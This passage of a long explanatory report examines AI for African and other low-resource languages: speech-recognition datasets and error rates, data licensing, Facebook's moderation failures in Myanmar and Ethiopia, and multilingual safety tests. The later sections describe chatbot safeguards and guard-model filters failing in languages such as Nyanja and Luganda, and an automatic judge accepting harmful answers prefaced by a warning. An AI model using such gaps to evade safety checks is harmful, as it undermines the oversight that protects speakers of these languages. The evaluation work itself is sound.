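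Search tools could supply local details, but only if they find the right document. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) found that models judged claims with more than 98% accuracy when given the correct document. They did much worse when they had to search Wikipedia themselves, and were less accurate on claims from the Global South than on claims from the Global North.

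*MultiGlobeQA* also found mixed results. When models looked up facts in a structured database, five of the nine did better on questions about low-income regions than on those about high-income ones, but Gemini 3 Flash's gap in favour of high-income regions grew to 8.6 points.

Search therefore works best where somebody has gathered reliable local material, as Penda did with Kenyan guidelines. It helps less with questions about the Shilluk, whose early history survives mostly in oral tradition.

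### Can 500 questions represent a culture?

Tonja and colleagues acknowledge that their questions leave out differences between regions, generations and communities, and that the question writers' own ideas of what counts as culture shaped the test. They list one writer for each language. None of the writers was over 40 and all had found the work through an English-language website, so an older farmer would probably have asked about different things.

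This also makes comparisons between countries unreliable. On the written English questions, Gemini scored 66% for Malawi and 88% for the Kikuyu set from Kenya, but the Malawian writer may have written harder questions. Comparisons between models, or between English and a local language, are more reliable because the questions stay the same.

A model's score on snacks and festivals is also a poor measure of whether its practical advice is safe. Neurologists found the errors in Uganda only by reading the model's reasoning, and a model that correctly named every dish in the photographs could still make the same errors.

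## Speech recognition and the African voice datasets

Most of the tests described so far use written questions, but many people in developing countries cannot comfortably write their first language. Some never learned to read, others learned in English, French or Swahili, and many languages have no standard spelling. Kenya alone has more than 60 languages, and *AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 50 of them have no public digital resources. People who speak a language but do not write it need AI services that understand speech.

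African Next Voices is one of the largest attempts to collect the recordings such services need. In September 2025 it released about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages of Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, according to Semafor's *Researchers work to bridge AI language gap in Africa* (2025). The Gates Foundation gave $2.2 million, according to Digital Watch's *New project expands AI access for African languages*, and Meta also contributed. By 2026 the project had grown to more than 18,000 hours in 24 languages and seven countries, according to a review by Lanfrica, which catalogues African language data. Way With Words, a company that worked on the South African recordings, summarises the review in *African Speech Data Is Reaching a New Level*.

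### How software learns to transcribe

Developers usually train a speech recogniser in two steps. They first hide short stretches of sound in recordings that have no transcripts, and the model learns to predict what is missing. This teaches it which sounds tend to occur together. They then fine-tune the model on recordings with transcripts, which teaches it how people write those sounds. The second step needs far fewer hours of recordings, but someone who knows the language has to transcribe them.

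The usual measure of quality is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues (2025), in *Swivuriso*, a paper on the South African recordings, give an example in isiZulu.

| Spoken | ziningi | izindaba | zezinkampani | ezikwazile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | ziningi | izindaba | zenkampani | ezikwazile |
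| Result | correct | correct | wrong | correct |

The model got one word wrong in a four-word phrase, writing "of the company" instead of "of the companies", so the word error rate is 25%. If it had also missed the first word and added an extra one at the end, it would have made three errors, and the rate would have been 75%.

The error rate can exceed 100% when a model adds words that nobody said. Before fine-tuning, a version of Whisper, OpenAI's freely available speech model, had an error rate of 223% on the Setswana recordings because it added so many words. Fine-tuning on those recordings lowered the rate to 13%.

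The word error rate can also make a transcript look worse than it is. The isiZulu transcript lacks only two of 40 characters, counting spaces, so its character error rate is 5%. In *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages*, Chen, Adeleke and Downey (2026) found a word error rate of 79% in Yoruba but a character error rate of 31%. A chatbot might still work out what a caller meant from misspelt words, but a nurse who needs a written record of a prescription needs a more accurate transcript.

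### What Meta's 1,600 languages amount to

In November 2025 Meta released Omnilingual ASR, a free family of automatic speech recognition (ASR) models for more than 1,600 languages. More than 500 of these languages had never had a speech recogniser. Meta trained the models on 4.3 million hours of untranscribed audio, then on transcribed speech from public collections and from speakers whom local partners recruited and paid (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, *Omnilingual ASR*, 2025).

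Users can also add an unlisted language by supplying a few recordings with transcripts. Given ten examples, the model got 14% of characters wrong in languages it had never trained on, compared with 26% for a standard version without examples.

Meta's published results are mostly character error rates. In one comparison, the largest model had an error rate of 10% or less in 1,237 of 1,570 languages. It did much worse in 546 languages with less than ten hours of transcribed speech, where the average was 18% and only 195 languages were below 10%.

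A language that just meets the 10% mark for character error rate may still have about a third of its words transcribed wrongly. *PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft's research laboratory in Nairobi, tested 52 freely available models on 39 African languages. Meta's largest model came first, with a median character error rate of 9% and a median word error rate of 34%.

Meta's models nevertheless took the first 11 places, well ahead of the next model, which Microsoft had adapted and which had a median word error rate of 96%. Meta's most accurate version transcribed only about seven minutes of speech per minute on an expensive graphics processor, while a faster version managed 128 minutes but got 39% of words wrong. A helpline with many callers might have to use the faster version and accept the extra errors.

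Much of the audio in Meta's own tests is also easier to transcribe than everyday speech. Most of the languages come from a collection that consists mainly of religious readings. One version of the model got 3% of characters wrong on that collection and 21% on Meta's new recordings, which include spontaneous speech and background noise. The two collections cover different languages, so the style of speech explains only part of the difference.

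### Accents, phone lines and mixed languages

Switching to English does not solve the problem for Africans whose own languages are poorly recognized. Awobade, Sanni and colleagues (2026) found in *AfriVox* that Whisper's large version got 2% of words wrong in a standard collection of English audiobooks. It got 19% wrong in recordings from the parliaments of Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, and 26% wrong in a collection of African-accented English that includes medical speech. Noise and unfamiliar vocabulary account for some of the gap, so it overstates the effect of accent.

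Whisper's documentation lists Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba as supported, but the medium-sized Whisper model had word error rates above 100% in all three. Whisper sometimes filled silences with unrelated words. Some chatbots that accept audio paraphrased the speaker, or answered a question instead of transcribing it.

Several of the same researchers work for Intron, a company that sells speech recognition for African languages. *AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) later compared Intron's model, Sahara-v2, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the faster design of Meta's largest model on unscripted speech. The table gives word error rates in percent.

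| Language | Meta | Gemini 3 Flash | Sahara-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Kinyarwanda | 10 | 17 | 7 |
| Zulu | 20 | 24 | 26 |
| Amharic | 33 | 25 | 25 |
| Yoruba | 36 | 30 | 27 |
| Luganda | 42 | 31 | 39 |
| Hausa | 50 | 27 | 28 |
| Fula | 56 | 73 | 35 |
| **Average of 14 languages** | **32** | **32** | **24** |

The comparison may favour Intron. The company used its best model to flag recordings with suspiciously high error rates, then listened to them and removed the bad ones. Faulty recordings that only the other models transcribed poorly would have stayed in. The very low error rates for Swahili and Kinyarwanda may also be misleadingly low, because the models' training data could have included some of the test recordings.

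Awobade and colleagues warn that speech recognition is particularly weak on numbers and names. Sahara-v2 got 20% of words wrong in sentences containing numbers and 23% in sentences containing names, compared with 16% in general speech. But Meta's model did no worse on such sentences than on others. The rates also count every word in the sentence, so they do not show how often a model gets the number itself wrong, which is what matters for a payment or a dose.

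The gap between coverage and usefulness is clearest in Hausa. Keren and colleagues report that health workers in Nigeria are using Meta's system to transcribe Hausa in community clinics, but give no error rate there. In Intron's test, the faster design got half the Hausa words wrong. The error rate would probably be lower with the more accurate design, and might also be lower in a quiet consulting room.

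There is less evidence on phone calls. Phone lines carry a narrower range of sound than the recordings in most collections, so Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, reduced 5% of its training audio to phone quality. Marivate and colleagues trained two models on about six hours per language of an older South African collection recorded by phone, and the models got 35% and 45% of words wrong. They did about equally well on samples of two other collections. This suggests developers can train a model to cope with phone sound. However, the speakers in the phone collection were reading from scripts, and a caller on a bus is much harder to understand.

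Mixed languages cause problems even in scoring. In one South African recording, the reference transcript was in English, but the speaker had translated part of it into isiZulu. The model transcribed what the speaker said, and the scoring software counted it as wrong. *Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP* (2025) explains that researchers in Mali limited accents and mixed speech in about 423 hours of Bambara recordings to make training simpler. A model trained only on those recordings will presumably do worse with people who switch between Bambara and French.

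### How the Kenyan team collected 3,000 hours

For the Kenyan part of African Next Voices, Wanzare and colleagues chose Dholuo, Kikuyu, Kalenjin, Maasai and Somali to include each of Kenya's main language families and as many speakers as possible. They left out Swahili, which already had more than 20 data sets.

The team wanted three quarters of the speech to be spontaneous, since people reading aloud rarely hesitate, repeat themselves or switch languages. It prepared 4,727 written prompts and 5,469 pictures for people to talk about for up to 90 seconds. Farming was the most common topic. In South Africa, the project trained its prompt writers to ask "What is your favourite fruit, and why?" because without "why", people could answer in one word.

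Respected local people recruited the speakers, who recorded themselves with a phone app. Some hesitated to give their identity numbers, or expected cash on the spot. The app crashed often at first and was unreliable on older, cheaper phones. A total of 4,677 people contributed.

Speakers earned about $16 for each hour of accepted speech. Transcribers earned $38 an hour, and people who wrote or translated sentences for others to read earned eight cents a sentence. An hour of accepted reading takes 800 to 1,000 sentences, so if all the text had to be new, it could cost $64 to $80, several times what the reader earned.

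The app checked for background noise before it accepted a recording. Reviewers then listened to it, and native speakers typed out the spontaneous speech, marking pauses and words from other languages. A second group checked the transcripts. Reviewers rejected 1.5–5% of the scripted recordings and 6–17% of the spontaneous ones, mostly for poor sound or background noise. These checks make the transcripts more reliable, but they exclude recordings from noisy places, such as markets and roadsides, where many people would use a voice service.

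The speakers were not typical of the people who most need such a service either. Of the Kenyan contributors, 64% had attended college or university and fewer than 3% had only primary schooling. The team had aimed for at least 15% from each age group, including people over 60, but only about 5% said they were over 40, although nearly 40% gave no age. Across the whole project, people aged 50 and over supplied 2.4% of the hours, according to Way With Words.

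The finished Kenyan collection has 669 hours of scripted speech and 2,336 hours of spontaneous speech, though the team had transcribed only 60% of the spontaneous Dholuo. The team published the data on Hugging Face and kept back 5% as a hidden test set. No speaker appears in both the training and test recordings.

The best evidence that such recordings help comes from South Africa. Masakhane, a grassroots network of researchers working on African languages, supported a project there by Marivate and colleagues. The team trained one copy of Whisper on its new recordings and another on NCHLT, an older collection of recordings of people reading aloud.

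| Trained on | Word error rate on new recordings | Word error rate on NCHLT |
|---|---|---|
| New recordings | 24% | 29% |
| NCHLT | 71% | 14% |

The model trained on the old collection of scripted speech failed on the new recordings, most of which are spontaneous, while the model trained on the new recordings did almost as well on the old collection as on the new one.

### How many hours a language needs

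CLEAR Global, a nonprofit that works on language access, compiled experiments on how errors fall as the amount of transcribed speech grows. The Gates Foundation also funded this work.

| Language | Hours of training speech | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 100 | 10.9% |
| Kinyarwanda | 200 | 9.8% |
| Swahili | 200 | 9.7% |
| Swahili | 400 | 8.8% |
| Zulu | 250 | 16.3% |
| Kikuyu | 140 | 25.2% |
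| Fula | 120 | 40% |

The experiments used different models, so small differences between languages mean little. Taking all its results together, CLEAR Global estimates that each doubling of the hours cuts the word error rate by 19.2%. It stresses that the figure is only illustrative. As a formula, this is

new error rate = old error rate × (new hours ÷ old hours)^−0.31

A language with an error rate of 30% after 50 hours of speech would fall to about 24% after 100 hours, 20% after 200 and 16% after 400. Halving the error rate takes more than nine times as much speech.

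The South African results provide a rough check on the formula. The error rate for isiXhosa was 39.6% with 50 hours of training speech and 24.2% with 250 hours, close to the 24.1% the formula predicts. However, the error rate for Tshivenda stopped falling at about 14% after 150 hours, and doubling the Kinyarwanda and Swahili data in the table cut errors by only about 10%. The formula seems to overestimate the gains from more data once a model is already fairly accurate.

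Bad transcripts can keep extra hours of recordings from improving a model. The Kikuyu model improved slowly or not at all as its data grew. CLEAR Global found recordings without text, accented letters stored in two different ways, and unexplained tags such as "[cs]" and "[pause]" in the transcripts. The Kenyan team of African Next Voices used tags like these for mixed language and pauses, so the data may well have come from its collection. If so, some of the trouble arose because users lacked the documentation, which is easy to fix.

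Africa has some 2,000 languages. Recording 200 hours in each would take 400,000 hours, more than 20 times what African Next Voices has collected. The 2025 release cost the Gates Foundation about $240 per hour of speech. At that rate, the recordings would cost nearly $100 million. The actual cost would probably be higher, because Meta and the universities also contributed, and speakers and trained transcribers are harder to find for small languages. A large AI company could afford this, but the earlier model of how companies choose languages suggests that few of these languages would repay the cost. CLEAR Global concludes that present data and investment are unlikely to be enough for most African languages.

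Starting from a model that has already learned many languages can reduce the hours of transcribed speech needed. Keren and colleagues fine-tuned small models on 11 languages with six to ten hours each. Several reached character error rates below 5%, but Eloyi, a Nigerian language, stayed at about 29%. Spontaneous speech is harder. In *WaxalNet* (2026), a Meta model fine-tuned on about 26 hours of Acholi, a Ugandan language, still got 33% of words wrong. Across the 19 African languages in that study, the word error rate ranged from 11% in Luganda to 69% in Ikposo, a language of Togo and Ghana.

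CLEAR Global added synthetic speech to real recordings, using language models to write sentences and other software to read them aloud. Speech recognition errors fell by only around 6% in Dholuo and Chichewa, too little to make either model practical. Some language models wrote Hausa when asked for sentences in Kanuri. In June 2026 the World Bank and the Gates Foundation began their own project on Chichewa, the most widely spoken language in Malawi.

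Google's WAXAL collection, named after the Wolof word for "speak", is the other large recent source of African speech. Its African partners, including Makerere University in Uganda, asked people to describe pictures in their own language. *WAXAL* (2026) reports over 14,100 hours in 27 languages, up from the 11,000 hours in 21 languages that Google's *Introducing WAXAL* reported at launch. Only 2,340 hours, in 19 languages, have transcripts. The rest is useful for the first step of training but cannot teach a model to turn speech into text. Fine-tuning on the transcribed part cut Whisper's average word error rate by up to 58%.

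### Who should control the recordings

The Kenyan and South African teams released their recordings under CC BY 4.0, an open licence. Anyone may copy the recordings, change them and build commercial products with them, as long as they credit the creators and say what they changed. Google or OpenAI could train a paid service on the recordings without asking or paying anyone. The Kenyan team also published rules against surveillance, and the South African team published rules against voice cloning. These rules may be hard to enforce, because the licence forbids people who pass the data on from adding restrictions.

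Critics call such free use extraction. A Kenyan speaker receives a single payment of $16 for an hour of accepted speech, while a company can use the recording for as long as it likes and owes the community nothing. The company may then sell the resulting product to the people whose voices it trained on. Marivate and colleagues chose the open licence for their own data but accept much of this criticism. They argue that standard licences can weaken a community's control over its language, and that unrestricted access can deepen existing inequalities.

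One alternative is a Creative Commons licence that bars commercial use. Mozilla Data Collective's *NaijaVoices (Lanfrica Labs)* lists recordings in several Nigerian languages under such terms. But these terms also prevent a start-up in Lagos from selling a product based on the recordings.

The Nwulite Obodo licence tries to avoid that problem by giving people in Africa and other developing countries easier terms, while users elsewhere can be required to share the benefits. Anyone who adapts the data must share the new version within the region. The Esethu licence instead puts licence fees into collecting more data and employing local people. The collection that Marivate and colleagues cite as using it contains nine hours of speech from eight people, so it is not yet clear that fees can pay for anything on the scale of African Next Voices.

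Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, keeps tighter control over the recordings it holds. Its licence is based on *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship, and Te Hiku regards itself as the guardian of the recordings rather than their owner. Outsiders need its permission to use them, and the use has to benefit Māori.

Supporters of open data reply that restricted recordings stay out of the models most people use, which harms the people who speak those languages. Keren and colleagues argue similarly that leaving a language unsupported is itself a choice that harms its speakers. They also found that adding their new recordings to a model's training data cut the character error rate from 39% to 12% in 13 languages that other collections already covered, and from 47% to 23% in languages new to the model. Withholding good recordings from a widely used model can therefore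 make it work much worse for their speakers.

This is a strong argument against keeping recordings from everyone, but a weaker one against charging large companies. Intron's results suggest that a regional company can match or beat Google and Meta in many African languages, so speakers could benefit even if only local developers may use the data freely. The case for charging depends largely on whether a large company would pay. For a language like Hausa, it could record its own speakers instead, as Google did for WAXAL. For a language with 50,000 speakers, it would probably neither pay nor make its own recordings, unless a funder paid for the data, for example through the kind of market discussed later. Without such a funder, open release is the most likely way for the language to reach a widely used product, and the community has little bargaining power to lose.

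## Facebook in Myanmar and Ethiopia: safety systems without the language

A company that neglects a language may also fail to protect the people who speak it. The best-documented examples come from Facebook, which uses software and human reviewers to find posts that break its rules. In Myanmar and then in Ethiopia, Facebook gained millions of users before it could reliably read what they wrote. (Its parent company renamed itself Meta in 2021.)

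### Myanmar: two reviewers, then sixty

By 2018 about 20 million of Myanmar's 50 million people used Facebook, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes Facebook’s Publication of its Human Rights Impact Assessment in Myanmar* (2018). In 2017 the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh, while hostile posts about them spread on Facebook.

An August 2018 Reuters investigation found that Facebook had only two Burmese-speaking reviewers in early 2015 and about 60 by mid-2018. Facebook's software also translated Burmese poorly. It turned a post calling for the killing of Muslims into "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar", so a reviewer who read only the English would have seen nothing wrong.

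Facebook (2018) acknowledged that the way phones stored Burmese also made automatic detection harder. Many phones in Myanmar used Zawgyi, a local encoding, instead of the international Unicode standard. The same sentence therefore had two different strings of codes, and software trained on one could not process the other without converting it.

In March 2018 Marzuki Darusman, the head of a UN fact-finding mission, said social media had played a "determining role" in Myanmar, according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018). The mission's written findings that September, in the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission on Myanmar* (2018), were more guarded. The investigators called Facebook a useful instrument for people spreading hate in a country where Facebook was the internet for most users. They judged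 the company's response slow and ineffective, though improving, and regretted that it could not give them figures on hate speech in Myanmar.

On the day in August when the mission first published its findings, Facebook admitted it had been "too slow to act", according to Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018). It also banned the army's commander-in-chief, the army's television network, and dozens of pages and accounts with almost 12 million followers between them, CyberScoop reported.

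Facebook had also paid BSR, a consultancy, to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar. BSR worked from May to September 2018 and kept editorial control, according to its *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018). Summarising the result in *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar* (2018), Facebook's Alex Warofka wrote that before 2018 the company had not done enough to stop people using Facebook to stir up division and incite violence, but that BSR thought it was now taking the right steps. Because both statements come from Facebook, the admission is stronger evidence than the praise.

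In the third quarter of 2018, Facebook acted on about 64,000 pieces of content in Myanmar that broke its hate-speech rules. Facebook said its software found 63% of them before any user reported them, up from 13% at the end of 2017. That percentage covers only the content Facebook acted on and leaves out posts that both software and users missed, so it does not measure how much hate speech stayed up.

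### Ethiopia: no classifier for Amharic or Oromo

War broke out in November 2020 between Ethiopia's government and forces from the northern region of Tigray. Nearly a year earlier, David Kaye, then the UN's expert on freedom of expression, had urged social media companies to set up a fast way for Ethiopian civil society groups to report dangerous posts. *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) recounts his appeal and what followed.

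In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released thousands of pages of internal documents. According to Reuters, which reported on them that October, Facebook had no classifier (software that sorts posts into categories) for hate speech in Amharic or Oromo, the two most widely spoken languages in Ethiopia, in 2020. It also had no classifier for misinformation in Burmese, two years after the UN report. Facebook replied that it had since built hate-speech detection for both Ethiopian languages.

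According to another of the documents, which the New York Times described, Facebook devoted 87% of the time it budgeted for classifying misinformation to the United States and 13% to the rest of the world, although North America had only about 10% of its daily users. The US therefore got roughly 60 times as much time per user as everywhere else. Facebook said the figures were incomplete because they left out its outside fact-checkers, most of whom worked in other countries. The figures also cover misinformation, not hate speech, and do not show how much time Facebook devoted to Ethiopia or any other single country outside the US.

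In October 2021, Facebook posts identified Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University, as Tigrayan and accused him of links to the Tigray People's Liberation Front, the party fighting the government. Users called him a "snake". Some complained that the posts would only warn him and urged others to act quickly. Three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home from the university and shot him dead.

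Meta says it has invested heavily in moderation and works with local partners who know the languages. Some of its Ethiopian partners told journalists that Meta was slow to act on the posts they reported. One recalled Facebook staff replying that they were not "arbiters of truth". Gathimba cites internal documents as evidence that Facebook preferred "soft actions" to removing hateful posts, because removal could reduce the user engagement it was trying to increase. If so, better software for Amharic would have solved only part of the problem.

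### Why a classifier needs examples in each language

To train a classifier for hate speech, people who know the language read thousands of posts and label each one according to the company's rules. The classifier gives each post a score between 0 and 1, and training adjusts its parameters to bring the scores closer to the human labels. Developers then choose a cut-off. The platform may automatically remove posts that score above it, show them to fewer people or send them to a human reviewer.

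A model trained on many languages can apply some of what it learns from English labels to Amharic. The transfer works best for openly violent sentences that mean the same in both languages, and less well for local slurs and ordinary words used as threats. The word "snake" is harmless in most posts, so a classifier needs examples from Ethiopia to learn when it is harmful. Developers also need labelled Amharic posts to test whether the classifier works in Amharic.

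The invented numbers below show what happens when a classifier has too few training examples. A good classifier and a weak one each check a million posts a day, of which 1,000 are hateful. The good one wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless posts and the weak one 1%. Reviewers can read 2,000 flagged posts a day and pick them at random.

| | Good classifier | Weak classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts flagged | 800 | 400 |
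| Harmless posts flagged | 999 | 9,990 |
| Share of flagged posts that are hateful | 44% | 4% |
| Hateful posts that reviewers find | 800 | 77 |

The weak classifier flags half as many hateful posts as the good one, but reviewers using it find less than a tenth as many, because harmless posts take up most of their time. If the software deleted everything it flagged, it would remove all 400 hateful posts, but also almost 10,000 harmless ones a day. A company can avoid this by raising the cut-off, but then the software misses more hate speech.

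Reviewers' decisions can also serve as labels for training classifiers. A company with two Burmese-speaking reviewers therefore collects few Burmese labels, which keeps its classifier weak and leaves more work for the reviewers.

### The lawsuit in Kenya

The professor's son, Abrham Meareg, sued Meta in Kenya's High Court in December 2022. The other petitioners are Fisseha Tekle, an Amnesty International legal adviser who had been falsely accused in Facebook posts of working for the Tigrayan party, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation that works on constitutional rights. They sued in Kenya because Meta's contractor Sama reviewed Facebook posts from the region at a centre in Nairobi.

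The plaintiffs in the Kenyan case against Meta want Facebook to stop promoting hateful posts and to employ enough reviewers who speak the right languages and have local knowledge, according to Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*. They also seek a fund for victims, which allAfrica's *Kenya* puts at $2.4 billion.

Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it because it had no staff or infrastructure in the country, its contract with Sama had ended in March 2023, and Facebook's terms of service send disputes to courts in the United States. The High Court rejected these arguments on 3 April 2025 and referred the case to a bench of at least three judges. According to Global Freedom of Expression's *Tekle Fisseha Mengistu and Katiba Institute and 1 Others vs Global Witness* (2025), one question for the judges is whether Facebook's systems treat some regions worse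 than others, in breach of Kenya's constitutional guarantee of equality. Amnesty International's *Kenya* (2025) reports that Meta's lawyers asked for permission to appeal.

Almost four years after the petitioners filed the case, the court was still dealing with preliminary questions. It scheduled a hearing for 12 November 2026 on whether the petitioners could add new evidence, which Meta opposed. According to Gathimba, the truce that had ended the war in Tigray had collapsed by then.

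### How much harm did the gaps cause?

The documents and Facebook's admissions show that the company protected speakers of Burmese, Amharic and Oromo less well than speakers of English. How much violence resulted is much less certain. According to Silicon Republic, the UN mission said the extent to which Facebook posts had led to discrimination and violence still had to be examined. This later statement is weaker than Darusman's claim of a "determining role".

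It is hard to know what would have happened in Myanmar without Facebook. The army organised the attacks on the Rohingya and had its own television network, so it did not depend on Facebook to carry them out. Hostile posts may have encouraged violence, but they also reflected existing hatred, so counting them cannot show how much violence they caused.

The case of Meareg Amare is more specific, because the posts named the professor and came only weeks before the killing. But the missing classifier is to blame only if it would have caught those posts, Facebook would have removed them in time, and the killers would not have acted without them. The petitioners also make a wider claim, that Facebook's recommendation system spread the posts, and they could win on it even if the lack of Amharic software made no difference.

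Test adverts avoid some of these difficulties because investigators know what they submitted. Before Kenya's 2022 election, the campaign groups Global Witness and Foxglove found that Facebook approved adverts in Swahili calling for ethnic violence and beheadings. Olofsson (2026), in *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded*, treats this as the predictable result of a system built for English. But the investigators also submitted English versions, which Facebook eventually approved too. The test is therefore good evidence that Facebook's advert checks were weak in Kenya, but not that language was the main reason.

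### Do chatbots repeat the pattern?

Chatbots start from a better position than Facebook did. Facebook had no hate-speech classifier for Amharic, while a chatbot trained to refuse harmful requests in English usually refuses at least some of them in other languages. A chatbot also answers one person at a time, whereas Facebook's recommendation system could show a post to thousands. But AI companies, like Facebook, offer their products in many languages before anyone has tested the safeguards in those languages.

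Government AI safety institutes and similar bodies from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the UK and elsewhere have run one of the few tests in which people who knew each language judged whether the answers were acceptable. They put up to 699 prompts to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B (Vij, Chua and colleagues, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2026). The ten languages were English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Cantonese, Malay, Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions.

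On average, 85.1% of answers were acceptable for one model and 73.7% for the other; the institutes did not reveal which was which. Most languages did slightly worse than English, but all were within about 10 to 15% of it. Even Mandarin and Japanese, which have plenty of data, fell behind. On privacy, English did worse than other languages, trailing the best by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other.

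The choice of model could matter more than the choice of language. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on a single type of harm. A developer in Nairobi could improve safety more by testing several models in Swahili than by waiting for one to improve.

Some answers were too garbled to judge. One Telugu prompt asked whether a named man in Yokohama was someone's biological parent. The model replied with incoherent Telugu about a film star, then switched to English and discussed where the actress Reese Witherspoon was born. The reply revealed nothing private, but only because the model failed to answer the question. If its Telugu improved, it might start giving harmful answers, so developers would need to test its safeguards again.

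The institutes also checked whether another language model could replace the human judges. Its ratings differed from theirs on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, but on no more than 5% in Swahili. It often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. Companies that rely on automatic scoring could also miss such answers.

These results come from a single run per language on 2024 models, so they are a poor guide to the chatbots on sale in late 2026. The institutes later applied a similar method to AI agents in English and eight other languages, as *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes.

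### Safety filters in ten African languages

Many chatbots also rely on a separate filter, a model that checks conversations for harmful content much as Facebook's classifiers check posts. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested such filters in ten African languages. Olofsson cites it as evidence that tests in English overestimate safety in other languages.

The test started from questions that Google had collected for an earlier project. They were written by 155 experts in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda, including health workers, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders. One is about a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from the health risks. For each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules on how a chatbot should respond in that country. Two other models then wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one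 that broke them. Google Translate put the rules and conversations into the African languages.

A filter has to decide whether each conversation breaks the rules. The researchers scored this with the F1 measure:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Recall is the share of violations that the filter catches, and precision is the share of its warnings that are correct. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for seven of the 15 models. The last two listed are general-purpose models used as filters.

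| Model | All in English | African conversation, English rules | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard 8B | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

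If half the conversations break the rules, as the design implies, a filter that flagged every conversation would score 67. Only two of the eight specialised filters clearly beat that when everything was in an African language. The first three filters in the table, however, apply fixed categories of harm and cannot adapt to new rules, which helps explain why NeMoGuard and Llama Guard did badly even in English.

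Most of the models did better when the rules stayed in English, so developers can write rules in English even if their users write in Hausa. This also suggests that poor translations of the rules caused some of the drop. An automatic check gave the Igbo rules an average quality score of 43%, and the researchers kept 98 of 388 Igbo test examples. They had no French or German version for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the decline is specific to African languages and how much any machine translation would cause.

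When everything was in the local language, a selection of the models misjudged 24% of conversations in Swahili, 32% in Zulu, 42% in Luganda and 44% in Nyanja, also called Chichewa. Random guessing would get about half wrong. The Nyanja figure is based on only 39 test examples, so the true rate could be quite different.

Abdullahi and colleagues point out that none of the models had been trained on African-language examples of this kind. They published about 15,000 such examples but have not shown that training on them improves a filter. Their automatic quality check covered only the test examples. Native speakers may need to correct many of the translations before they are used for training.

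### Which languages are ready for testing

Extending such tests to more languages requires models that work in those languages, because a refusal is little evidence of safety if the model did not interpret the request correctly. *Building Safer AI for All Languages* (Song, Cho and colleagues, 2026), written for South Korea's AI Safety Institute and the UN Development Programme, says that nobody can yet test models systematically for safety in most low-resource languages.

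*African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) assesses which African languages could go into safety tests now. It sorts 58 languages into three groups based on how much web text each language has, how well a Google model translates into it, how many people speak it and whether a country where it is spoken has a national AI policy. All but one of the 58 appear in FLORES-200, the collection of translated sentences also used to measure token premiums. Africa's remaining languages, well over 1,900, form a fourth group that needs basic resources before it can be tested.

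| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully ready | 15 | Amharic, Hausa, Nyanja, Somali, Swahili, Yoruba |
| Mostly ready | 10 | Oromo, Tswana, Tumbuka, Xhosa |
| Emerging | 33 | Ewe, Kikuyu, Luganda, Tigrinya, Wolof |

Ethiopia's languages fall into all three groups. Amharic and Somali are fully ready, Oromo is mostly ready, and Tigrinya is only emerging. In a separate check, GPT-4o often failed to reply in Tigrinya or Oromo when prompted in them. A company that tested only the fully ready languages would miss Tigrinya, the main language of Tigray, where the war took place.

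The groups measure readiness for testing, not safety. Nyanja is fully ready for testing, yet the filters in *UbuntuGuard* did worse in Nyanja than in Swahili or Zulu. A national AI policy is weak evidence that anyone can test a language, because a government can publish a policy without funding language work. Azime and colleagues found such policies in only 12 of 54 African countries. Kenya had only a draft, although Kenyan researchers had taken part in the institutes' joint test.

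Companies that pledged in 2026 to test in more languages could still use the groups to decide where to start, but they would need to check each language separately, even in the upper groups. Tumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia, is mostly ready by this measure, but Abdullahi and colleagues had to drop it because almost none of the machine translations were usable. A safety test in Tumbuka would need people to write or translate the questions.

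## Whether language holds back AI use: Microsoft's country estimates

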